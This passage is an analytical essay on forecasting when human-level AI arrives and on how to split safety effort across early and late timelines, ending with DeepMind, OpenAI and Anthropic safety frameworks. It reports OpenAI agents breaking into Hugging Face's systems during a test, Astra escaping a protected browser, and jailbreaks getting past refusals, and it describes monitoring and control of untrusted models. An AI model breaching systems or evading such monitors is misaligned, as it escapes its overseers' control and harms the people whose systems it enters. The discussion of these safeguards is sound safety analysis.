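Lifland said his median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi. Cotra, now at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, her median for transformative AI was about 2050.

Lifland and colleagues supported the new date with several calculations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
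|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's effect on research per point of the capabilities index | July to December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

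These methods are not independent, because they all rely on recent data from AI companies, mostly Anthropic, and several depend directly on METR's estimate or on the employees' reports.

Only the last method includes the whole feedback loop. The full model simulates many futures, each with different values for unknown quantities, such as how quickly research taste improves. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because runs that met both conditions were usually accelerating less sharply than runs selected only for the November speedup.

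Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance, so the remaining runs come from the edge of the distribution, where unusual values happen to combine to give the right number. These runs may match the November figure for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in the model but did not reach a firm conclusion.

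A forecaster could also have responded to the 4% by doubting the measurement. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting a speedup of about 1.7 if it were real, and a 5% chance if the true value were much smaller. The report would then raise the probability that the speedup is real from 4% to 40%. If the chance of a mistaken report were 20% instead of 5%, the probability would rise only to 14%. The forecasters had other reasons to believe METR, including years of similar statements from the companies, and no one has to trust a model more than an investigation. But someone who had trusted the model in August should not have treated METR's figure as a fact in November.

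thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and said that the big revisions mostly showed that people had ignored earlier evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI that makes research 1.7 times as fast makes later discoveries arrive sooner, but it doesn't necessarily start a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next. The loop requires AI to add research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find.

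Economists describe this race with a number often called *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers the same computers can run. If r is 1, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and each doubling takes as long as the last. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1 unless people also add computers.

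Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r, the returns to software R&D, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024). Their estimates were above 1 for some kinds of software and below 1 for others, with wide uncertainty.

| r | Each doubling takes | First two doublings | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% less time than the last | 1.8 years | 4.5 years |
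| 1.2 | 10% less | 1.9 years | 6.5 years |
| 1.0 | the same time | 2.0 years | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 10% more | 2.1 years | 16 years |
| 0.8 | 20% more | 2.2 years | 26 years |

After two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are less than five months apart, well within the uncertainty of any benchmark, but by the tenth they are more than 21 years apart. A forecaster who measured early progress almost perfectly could still be wrong about the date by decades. In Farmer and Lafond's work, forecast errors grow at most in proportion to the length of the forecast, but feedback multiplies an error at each step.

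A limited supply of compute for experiments could also weaken the loop. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argued that researchers' labor and compute depend on each other. If he is right, r for labor alone is lower than past data suggest, because companies added compute along with researchers. For example, if progress scales with the square root of labor, each doubling of labor makes progress 1.4 times as fast, so labor has to keep multiplying to maintain the acceleration.

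METR found no sign that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about these limits several times during the investigation and had little confidence in the finding. thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits. The public therefore cannot see the evidence for the conclusion that bears most directly on Erdil's argument.

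Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies can also hire more people, buy more data and run more experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI. If inputs explain most of the acceleration, it will last only as long as investors can keep increasing them.

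I think the evidence for a real speedup is now good, but only in that several weak measurements point the same way. The evidence that the speedup will produce further speedup is much weaker, because METR measured one year at one company, where people still directed the research. The Indian Express reports that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. A feedback loop driven by assistance stops growing once researchers have no more time to save, a limit that doesn't apply to autonomous work.

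### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive can itself change the date. Something similar happened in the semiconductor industry. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Chip makers later used that pace to set targets for themselves and their suppliers, which is partly why the trend lasted.

Short AI timelines can work the same way. Investors who expect human-level AI by 2028 will pay for more data centers, and a company that thinks its rivals are two years from success has a reason to hurry. METR carried out its investigation while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nobody has shown how much such forecasts speed up development, and investors also react to revenue, which has grown quickly. But a model that extrapolates from past spending includes whatever earlier forecasts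 added to that spending.

A forecast can also delay the event it predicts. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much, and in the same post they urge companies and governments to slow it. If people act on the warning and the system arrives in 2033, the forecast may have been correct and useful, but it would appear on a list of failed predictions as six years off. The forecasters could also use a minor slowdown to excuse a bad forecast, unless they say beforehand how large a slowdown would mean the forecast no longer applies.

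Publishing the evidence behind a forecast might make human-level AI arrive sooner. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing the redacted information would also help outsiders judge how close human-level AI is.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which give separate probabilities for different levels of investment or different policies. A forecaster might put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 at 60% if spending keeps growing and no country restricts training, and at 20% if the leading countries limit the largest training runs. A government can compare the two numbers to estimate how much a restriction would lower that chance. It can check only one of the forecasts afterwards, because only one of the conditions will have occurred.

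## How to divide safety effort across possible arrival dates

People who want human-level AI to be safe have to do much of their work before it arrives. But they can't tell whether they have one year or thirty, and a project that suits one timeline may be useless on the other.

### The medium term

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) treated the period between today's systems and human-level AI as a subject of its own. Most people who worried about AI belonged to one of two camps, one concerned with its present effects and the other with machines that match or surpass people. Baum hoped this period would give them common ground. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson and colleagues described it as a time when AI might transform societies while people still mostly control it.

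Baum defined near-term AI as systems that already exist or that developers have a clear path to building without a major breakthrough, and long-term AI as systems with at least human-level general intelligence. The medium term lies between them and ends when human-level AI arrives, so no one can say how long it will last without knowing when that will happen.

The medium term might not exist, because near-term AI is defined by how easy it is to build and human-level AI is defined by what it can do. If Aschenbrenner is right that present methods need only practical improvements to reach human level, human-level AI is itself near-term AI. If LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a new design, the medium term could last for decades.

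The length of the medium term also affects how useful present work will be when human-level AI arrives. A method for monitoring language models will help with the first human-level AI only if that AI resembles a language model. Baum expected a long medium term to bring more change, although he could imagine one in which a single breakthrough was missing for decades while everything else stayed much the same.

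Institutions may change less than technology. The UN Security Council has had the same five permanent seats since 1945, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change dates from 1988. A government body that starts work on AI now could still be in charge when human-level AI arrives, even if its founders never considered that possibility. The danger is that it could be hard to update, like the Security Council, whose members can't agree on what to change.

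Policies can be much less durable. Baum cites Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research, who recalled that the United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare in the 1920s and 1930s but dropped its opposition immediately after the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. When asked whether the country would keep opposing autonomous weapons, Schuette replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?"

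### What to do early and what to leave until later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which kinds of work lose value if people do them too soon. His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it plausible that such specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

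He also gave four reasons to start early:

- **Course setting.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, it wastes less effort the sooner it turns.
- **Self-improvement.** A skill or a more efficient organisation is useful for longer if people acquire it sooner.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until they finish the ninth, and some research also has to happen in order.

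Ord was least sure of the last reason, because examples from business suggested that a lead of a couple of years was enough. He concluded that people should mostly set directions and build the field over the following decade, and leave most research on specific risks until after that. He made an exception for some early research, to show that the risk was credible and to attract academics.

Ord based this schedule on the median date of 2040 from Müller and Bostrom's survey, which left more than 25 years. If human-level AI comes in 2027, the period he reserved for specific research has almost run out. If it comes in 2050, 24 years are left, nearly as many as he thought he had in 2014. His reasoning still applies in both cases, but it leads to opposite uses of next year's budget.

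Nearsightedness is less of a problem than it was in 2014, in one respect. Researchers can now test safety methods on transformers, which did not exist then and may resemble the first human-level AI, at least if it arrives soon.

### The case for preparing for early arrival

Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many others will have time to prepare for AI that arrives later. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that this could make early scenarios the better target for safety work even if they were unlikely.

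His argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a safety problem needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years of work, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 gives a one in three chance of solving it. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 also gives a one in three chance, but takes 9,000 researcher-years instead of 90. Each researcher-year is therefore worth a hundred times as much in the first case. In general, the value of a little extra work is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work that people will do before the deadline.

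Cotton-Barratt compared "soon", meaning within 20 years, with "later", meaning 20 to 70 years away. In his first model, the value of extra work on the early problem relative to the late one is

(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, and n is how relevant work done now would be to it. He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

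| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

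The first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that each field grows exponentially, so making a field 1% larger today makes it 1% larger at every later date. Under this assumption, a distant deadline doesn't reduce the value of extra work. The value depends on the size of the field so far, because the same effort adds a larger percentage to a smaller field. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late problem is about one and a half times as valuable.

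Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. The lowest estimates in the first model multiply to 0.12 and the highest to 153, though one person is unlikely to hold all the lowest or all the highest. He warned that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

The probability ratio has probably changed most since 2015. If the other estimates stayed the same, someone who now considers early and late arrival equally likely would get 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, so both would favor early scenarios. But the other estimates have probably changed too, since much safety research now uses present language models. If people have already done four times as much work on early scenarios as on late ones, the second model gives 0.25, which makes work on late scenarios four times as valuable as work on early ones.

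Early arrival may also be more dangerous, which would give safety work more risk to reduce. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They expect AI to improve fastest after automation in the 2027 scenario, leaving institutions less time to notice and correct mistakes. Many plans to stop AI systems from taking control use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, and this works less well if the stronger ones improve quickly.

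### The case for preparing for later arrival

Taylor and MacAskill point out that people can't postpone every slow project without losing something, so there is a drawback to preparing only for early arrival until it is clear that there is more time. Recruiting students, supporting politicians at the start of their careers and building a community of safety researchers in China all take years, however much money donors offer later. Work on early arrival does carry over to some extent, since the researchers it trains can move to other problems.

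Resources can also grow over time. Taylor and MacAskill report that effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Nine more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that the movement's funding grew even faster, by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, but still concludes that donors should probably spend more now. Money saved for later may also be lost. The FTX Foundation, one of the two funders the paper names, disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022.

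In *Broad Timelines*, his essay for Forethought, Ord defends slow projects with examples from his own career. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to start the field of AI governance, where hundreds of people now work.

Ord also calculates how much a slow project loses to the risk of early arrival. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives a 20% chance that AI will transform the world before then, so the book loses 20% of its expected value. Someone whose best option is several times as good as the second best should often accept that loss. Ord guesses that an option which takes five to ten years to produce results would remain the best one about half the time. These results depend on his wide forecast.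 If someone instead gives a 70% chance of arrival within five years, the same book loses 70% of its expected value.

A slow project may be useful even if nobody finishes it in time. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could ask a capable AI to continue an incomplete line of research. Without that earlier work, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This argument supports theoretical research more than a training course whose students have not graduated, and it holds only if people can still direct the AI and have time to use its results.

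Later arrival also leaves more time for politics to change. By 2035 other companies might lead the industry, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might create support for laws that no government would pass today. Ord advises people who take late arrival seriously to consider proposals that would fail now and to depend less on the current leaders of AI companies and governments. He also wants them to avoid claims that would discredit them if several years passed uneventfully.

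Unlike Ord and Cotton-Barratt, Taylor and MacAskill account for how good the future would be without an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future is good, so they estimated the chance of a near-best future in each scenario, assuming no takeover.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

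Their numbers differ by a factor of three to five, but both rate 2035 highest. They feared that very rapid progress would let a few people seize power, and that a long wait would give authoritarian governments more influence. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, on these figures someone should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one.

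The estimates are fragile, and Taylor and MacAskill say they could have put 2027 first on a different day. Their more useful point is that people with different resources should prepare for different dates. An experienced researcher can start this week, so early scenarios may suit them best. There are too few trained people and organisations for a donor to spend billions of dollars well in a year, so such a donor may do more good by preparing for about 2035. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend still later scenarios for people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover.

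### Two projects and three dates

In an invented example, Project A builds quick safeguards, and Project B trains people and sets up institutions. Each project cuts the risk of catastrophe by a number of percentage points that depends on when human-level AI arrives.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Average at odds of 30%, 40% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Project B | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.8 |

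Project B is clearly better at these odds, even though it achieves nothing if arrival is early. We can find when A becomes better by varying the chance of early arrival, p, while keeping the odds of middle to late arrival at 4 to 3. If arrival is early, A beats B by 4 points. Otherwise, B beats A by an average of (4 × 3 + 3 × 5)/7, or 3.86 points. A is therefore better when 4p is greater than 3.86(1 − p), so when p is above about 49%.

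Two planners who put the probability of early arrival at 10% and 45% would still fund the same project, because both estimates are below 49%, the point at which the choice changes. They don't need to settle their disagreement to make the decision.

The threshold depends on the scores. If the safeguards cut risk by 8 points instead of 4 after early arrival, the threshold would fall to about 33%. If a capable AI could continue B's unfinished research, so that B was worth 1 point instead of 0 after early arrival, it would rise to 56%. Testing how well the safeguards work could therefore change the decision as much as forecasting could.

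So far the planner has had to choose one project. In practice, the first part of a budget usually achieves more than the last, because people do the most useful work first. Suppose a project's benefit grows with the square root of spending, so that a quarter of the budget gets half the full benefit. At the original odds, the best split is 27% for A and 73% for B. This split reduces risk by 4.4 points on average, compared with 3.8 for spending everything on B.

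The sudden switch at 49% also disappears. The best share of the budget for A is 12% if early arrival has a 10% chance, 27% at 30%, 50% at 49% and 66% at 60%. Errors in estimating the odds matter much less. A planner who splits the budget evenly when the true chance of early arrival is 30% gets only 3% less than the best result.

The argument for a mix applies to the field as a whole, so each person can still specialise. Someone deciding where to work should ask which kind of project gets less effort than it would in the best mix. Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little to prepare for late arrival.

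### When a better forecast is worth paying for

A forecast has practical value only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a planner has to choose between A and B and can first pay for a study that reports either "early" or "not early". The table shows how many points the study would add on average, depending on how often its report is correct.

| Chance of early arrival before the study | 60% correct | 80% correct | Always correct |
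|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 49% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Suppose the planner starts with a 30% chance of early arrival. If the study is correct 80% of the time, a report of "early" raises that chance to 63%. The planner then switches from B to A, and being able to switch adds 0.4 points on average. If the study is correct only 60% of the time, the same report raises the chance to just 39%. The planner chooses B whatever the study reports, so the study doesn't help with this decision, even though it contains real information.

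The study also has to be worth more than the work it displaces. If benefits are proportional to spending and the study costs 5% of the budget, it reduces B's benefit by about 0.2 points, so the 80% study is worth buying. If it costs 15% of the budget, the reduction is almost 0.6 points and the planner should decline.

Forecasts are therefore most valuable to people who are close to changing their plans. The change in AI Impacts' forecast from 2047 to 2042 would probably not raise anyone's probability of arrival by 2028 past a 49% threshold. Lifland's change from about 2030 to 2027, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, might do so. A planner who could split the budget would gain less from any of these studies, because the planner would adjust the split only slightly. A study that takes two years would also finish too late to help anyone prepare for arrival within that time.

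Sarma and colleagues give a more practical reason to fund forecasting. Even if planners never learn the date, good indicators can reduce the risk of surprise and help them judge when to reconsider a policy that assumed a particular timeline. Cotton-Barratt similarly argued that a little effort might greatly improve the other numbers in his models, because people had hardly studied them.

### The costs of preparing too much or too little

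In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues describe harms from both too little and too much preparation. With too little, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards and governments might regulate in a panic. With too much, regulation might burden small companies more than large ones, obstruct open-source developers and prevent defensive uses of AI. Money spent on speculative dangers is also unavailable for present ones. Some people argue that planners should assume early arrival because preparing too late would be a disaster and preparing too early would only waste some money, but this argument leaves out the harms that excessive regulation might do.

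The second set of harms is easier to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument from disaster, taken to extremes, could justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. The report doesn't estimate how harmful either error is, and one may be more harmful than the other. It does recommend that governments assume the shorter of the plausible timelines for dangerous capabilities.

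Robust measures are worth taking whether human-level AI comes early or late. They include hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking their progress and creating forums where countries can coordinate. Timeline-dependent measures make sense only for some arrival dates. For example, strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if human-level AI will arrive early, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if there is time to wait.

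The division is less clear in practice. Even a government that plans to help displaced workers only after it sees job losses may need a forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to create, so the government has to start building them before it knows whether it will need them.

Calling a measure robust can also be a way to avoid a hard choice. Almost nobody objects to hiring experts or holding international meetings. Restricting the largest training runs is much more controversial, and whether it is the right choice may depend on how soon human-level AI will arrive. A government that funds only uncontroversial measures is still choosing to let those training runs continue.

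Some measures are robust across timelines only if planners agree on what is good. Sarma and colleagues recommend steady support for American AI research regardless of timelines, since research programmes and skilled workforces take years to develop. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2027 and thinks nobody is ready for it would regard faster AI research as harmful. Showing that a policy speeds up research on every timeline does not settle whether faster research is desirable.

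Many of the robust measures also resemble project B. Sarma and colleagues admit that under the shortest credible timelines, many of their preparations may not be ready in time, and they recommend starting immediately with those that can be done quickly. A measure that has no effect if AI arrives early can still be worth taking, but calling it "robust" hides the risk that it will come too late.

A measure can also be useful for every date without being the best use of money. Suppose project C cuts risk by 2.5 points whenever human-level AI arrives. With the diminishing returns described above, an even split between A and B does better for every date, cutting risk by 2.8 points for early arrival and 4.9 for middle or late arrival. A cautious official who compared C only with A or B alone might still choose C, because it has a better worst case than either. Cotton-Barratt likewise suggested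 separate efforts for early and late arrival instead of a single strategy meant to handle both.

Zvi Mowshowitz proposes a stricter test. A plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. A five-year programme to train researchers fails the first condition unless something else covers the next year, and a safety organisation that spends all its money by the end of 2027 fails the second. In the example, A and B together pass the test more easily than either does alone.

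The first part is very demanding for someone who thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is only somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would probably make superintelligence go well if someone built it that year, so he concludes that people need more time. Neither A nor B provides more time, so a measure to delay arrival would have to be a third project. It would also make B more valuable. In the example, moving 10 percentage points of probability from early to middle arrival would add half a point to B's expected benefit, on top of any direct benefit from the delay.

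## Safety plans in use that do not depend on a date

AI companies and governments have had to adopt safety plans without knowing when human-level AI will arrive. Some plans are measures that a company can introduce at short notice, while others take effect when a model shows a dangerous ability. Laws usually take effect on a fixed day, whatever AI can do by then. Since the summer of 2026, some companies have delayed parts of their own AI development, so when human-level AI arrives depends partly on their choices.

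### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) described how Google DeepMind plans to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity. The plan is for a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought it plausible that developers would build one by 2030, but were highly uncertain about the date.

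They concluded that their approach should be "anytime", meaning the company could put safety measures in place quickly whenever it needed them. They therefore chose measures that fit the way developers already train and run models. Theoretical research might eventually give stronger guarantees, and they thought it worth funding, but they left it out of the plan because it could take many years.

With most technologies, a company can release a product in stages, watch for harm and then fix what went wrong. Shah and colleagues think this is the right approach to most risks from AI too, but not to a disaster that humanity might not recover from. They compare the risk of such a disaster to the worry during the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists had to rule this out by calculation before they tested a bomb.

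To prevent misuse, the company tests models for dangerous abilities, restricts who can use them, monitors that use and protects the models from theft. It also has to guard against misalignment, in which a model knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. One remedy is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge can spot mistakes they would otherwise miss. In case training fails, the company treats the model like an employee it doesn't trust and limits what the model can access. A monitoring system that takes little compute checks everything the model does and passes suspicious cases to a stronger system.

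The plan assumes that general abilities improve fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and research effort. If they do, the company can test each new model, correct its mistakes and prepare for the next few steps without having to be ready for superintelligence at once. The assumption ties progress to these inputs, not to calendar time, so it could still hold if automated researchers did ten years' work in one and abilities improved enormously within that year. People would then have very little time to react, so Shah and colleagues expect AI eventually to do most of the intellectual work on safety. The plan would then depend on whether people could still check that work.

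The approach can still work if surprises are fairly small, rare and limited to narrow skills. Shah and colleagues cite research in which average benchmark scores were predictable to within 20 percentage points when compute grew tenfold. They found only a few cases in which a larger model jumped from guessing to more than 90% on a task. One was GPT-3's performance on arithmetic word problems, which took more than ten times the compute. This is good evidence against sudden jumps in many skills at once, but an error of 20 points is large if a company plans to introduce a safeguard at a particular score.

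Shah and colleagues think the company would very likely have missed some major problem if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human labor. A completely new type of AI would force them to reconsider the plan. Users might also find a way to get much more out of a model already on sale, which would give everyone an ability that nobody had tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists the possibility that a model's relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale among its limitations.

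### Commitments tied to capabilities

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes a way for AI developers to decide in advance when to strengthen safeguards. A developer promises that if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, specific safeguards will be in place. These might include blocking dangerous requests and protecting the model from theft. The developer also promises to delay deployment if necessary.

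People who disagree about timelines can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the dangerous ability in 2050 thinks the commitment will require almost nothing for decades, while someone who expects it next year thinks the safeguards will soon be essential. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

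OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also reduce the risk during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. In 2026 OpenAI's models reached both thresholds in cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
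|---|---|
| February | released the first model it treated as High |
| 7 August | announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra |
| 18 August | announced that it was rewriting the framework |
| 28 August | restarted a large training run it had paused |
| 1 September | rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | released Astra |

At the High level, OpenAI trained models to refuse harmful requests, added programs to detect such requests, and searched past use for signs of abuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

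Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra did much better than the previous model. While taking it, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

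Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI limited who could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work and added monitoring that stops the model if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company warned this monitoring could also interrupt legitimate work. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts on Astra still got past this layer of protection.

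This is the clearest case so far of a threshold changing what a company does, but the threshold was not the only cause. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency. Nobody can tell how long OpenAI would have paused if Astra's test results had been the only warning.

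The timing also exposes a weakness in the method. OpenAI's rules call for extra safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, but the company can't test a model's abilities until it has trained the model far enough to have them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the decisive results came from tests over the previous few days. Astra was released 27 days later. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough.

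About seven months passed between the High and Critical ratings. If OpenAI had waited for the High rating before starting work on a safeguard that takes a year to build, it would have been about five months late. Commitments of this kind don't need a date for human-level AI, but they do need a forecast of when a model will cross the next threshold. Shah and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to decide when to prepare each measure.

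### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels required for more dangerous models. It also required the company "to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this pledge.

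Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

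The company had also hoped that clear thresholds would persuade governments and competitors to act, but they mostly didn't. No single company could provide some of the safeguards it would need later. For example, RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also believes that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

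The pledge had exceptions from the start. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, admits that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He led the work on the new version, so he is not a neutral judge of if-then commitments or of the decision to weaken one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

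Critics disagree about how much changed. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had replaced hard barriers to releasing models with arguments it finds reasonable, though he appreciated its honesty. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

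Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. This schedule may be too slow if progress continues at its recent pace. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between reports.

The new policy also includes public safety goals with nonbinding target dates. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of these goals in October, almost three months early, by completing an automated way to find weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. A company can therefore set deadlines for its safety work without predicting when human-level AI will arrive, although it can't know whether those deadlines are early enough.

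The threshold most relevant to human-level AI is the one for automating AI research. Anthropic's test used to be whether a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but Anthropic (2026) noted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Version 3.0 changed the test to whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and the August report lists a further update.

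METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company may be close to this threshold, though METR used a different comparison period. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). In version 3.0, Anthropic committed to pursuing the relevant goals on its own list if a model crossed the research threshold. The stricter requirement, a strong argument that catastrophe had not become significantly more likely, was only a recommendation for the industry.

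### Whether a threshold leads to action

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating thresholds as "trip wires" that automatically cause a response. They observe that policy did not change dramatically after AI passed professional exams, topped benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, or gained users extremely quickly. They think people struggle to choose a meaningful threshold in advance, argue about its importance when AI reaches it, and can't foresee the circumstances in which they will have to respond.

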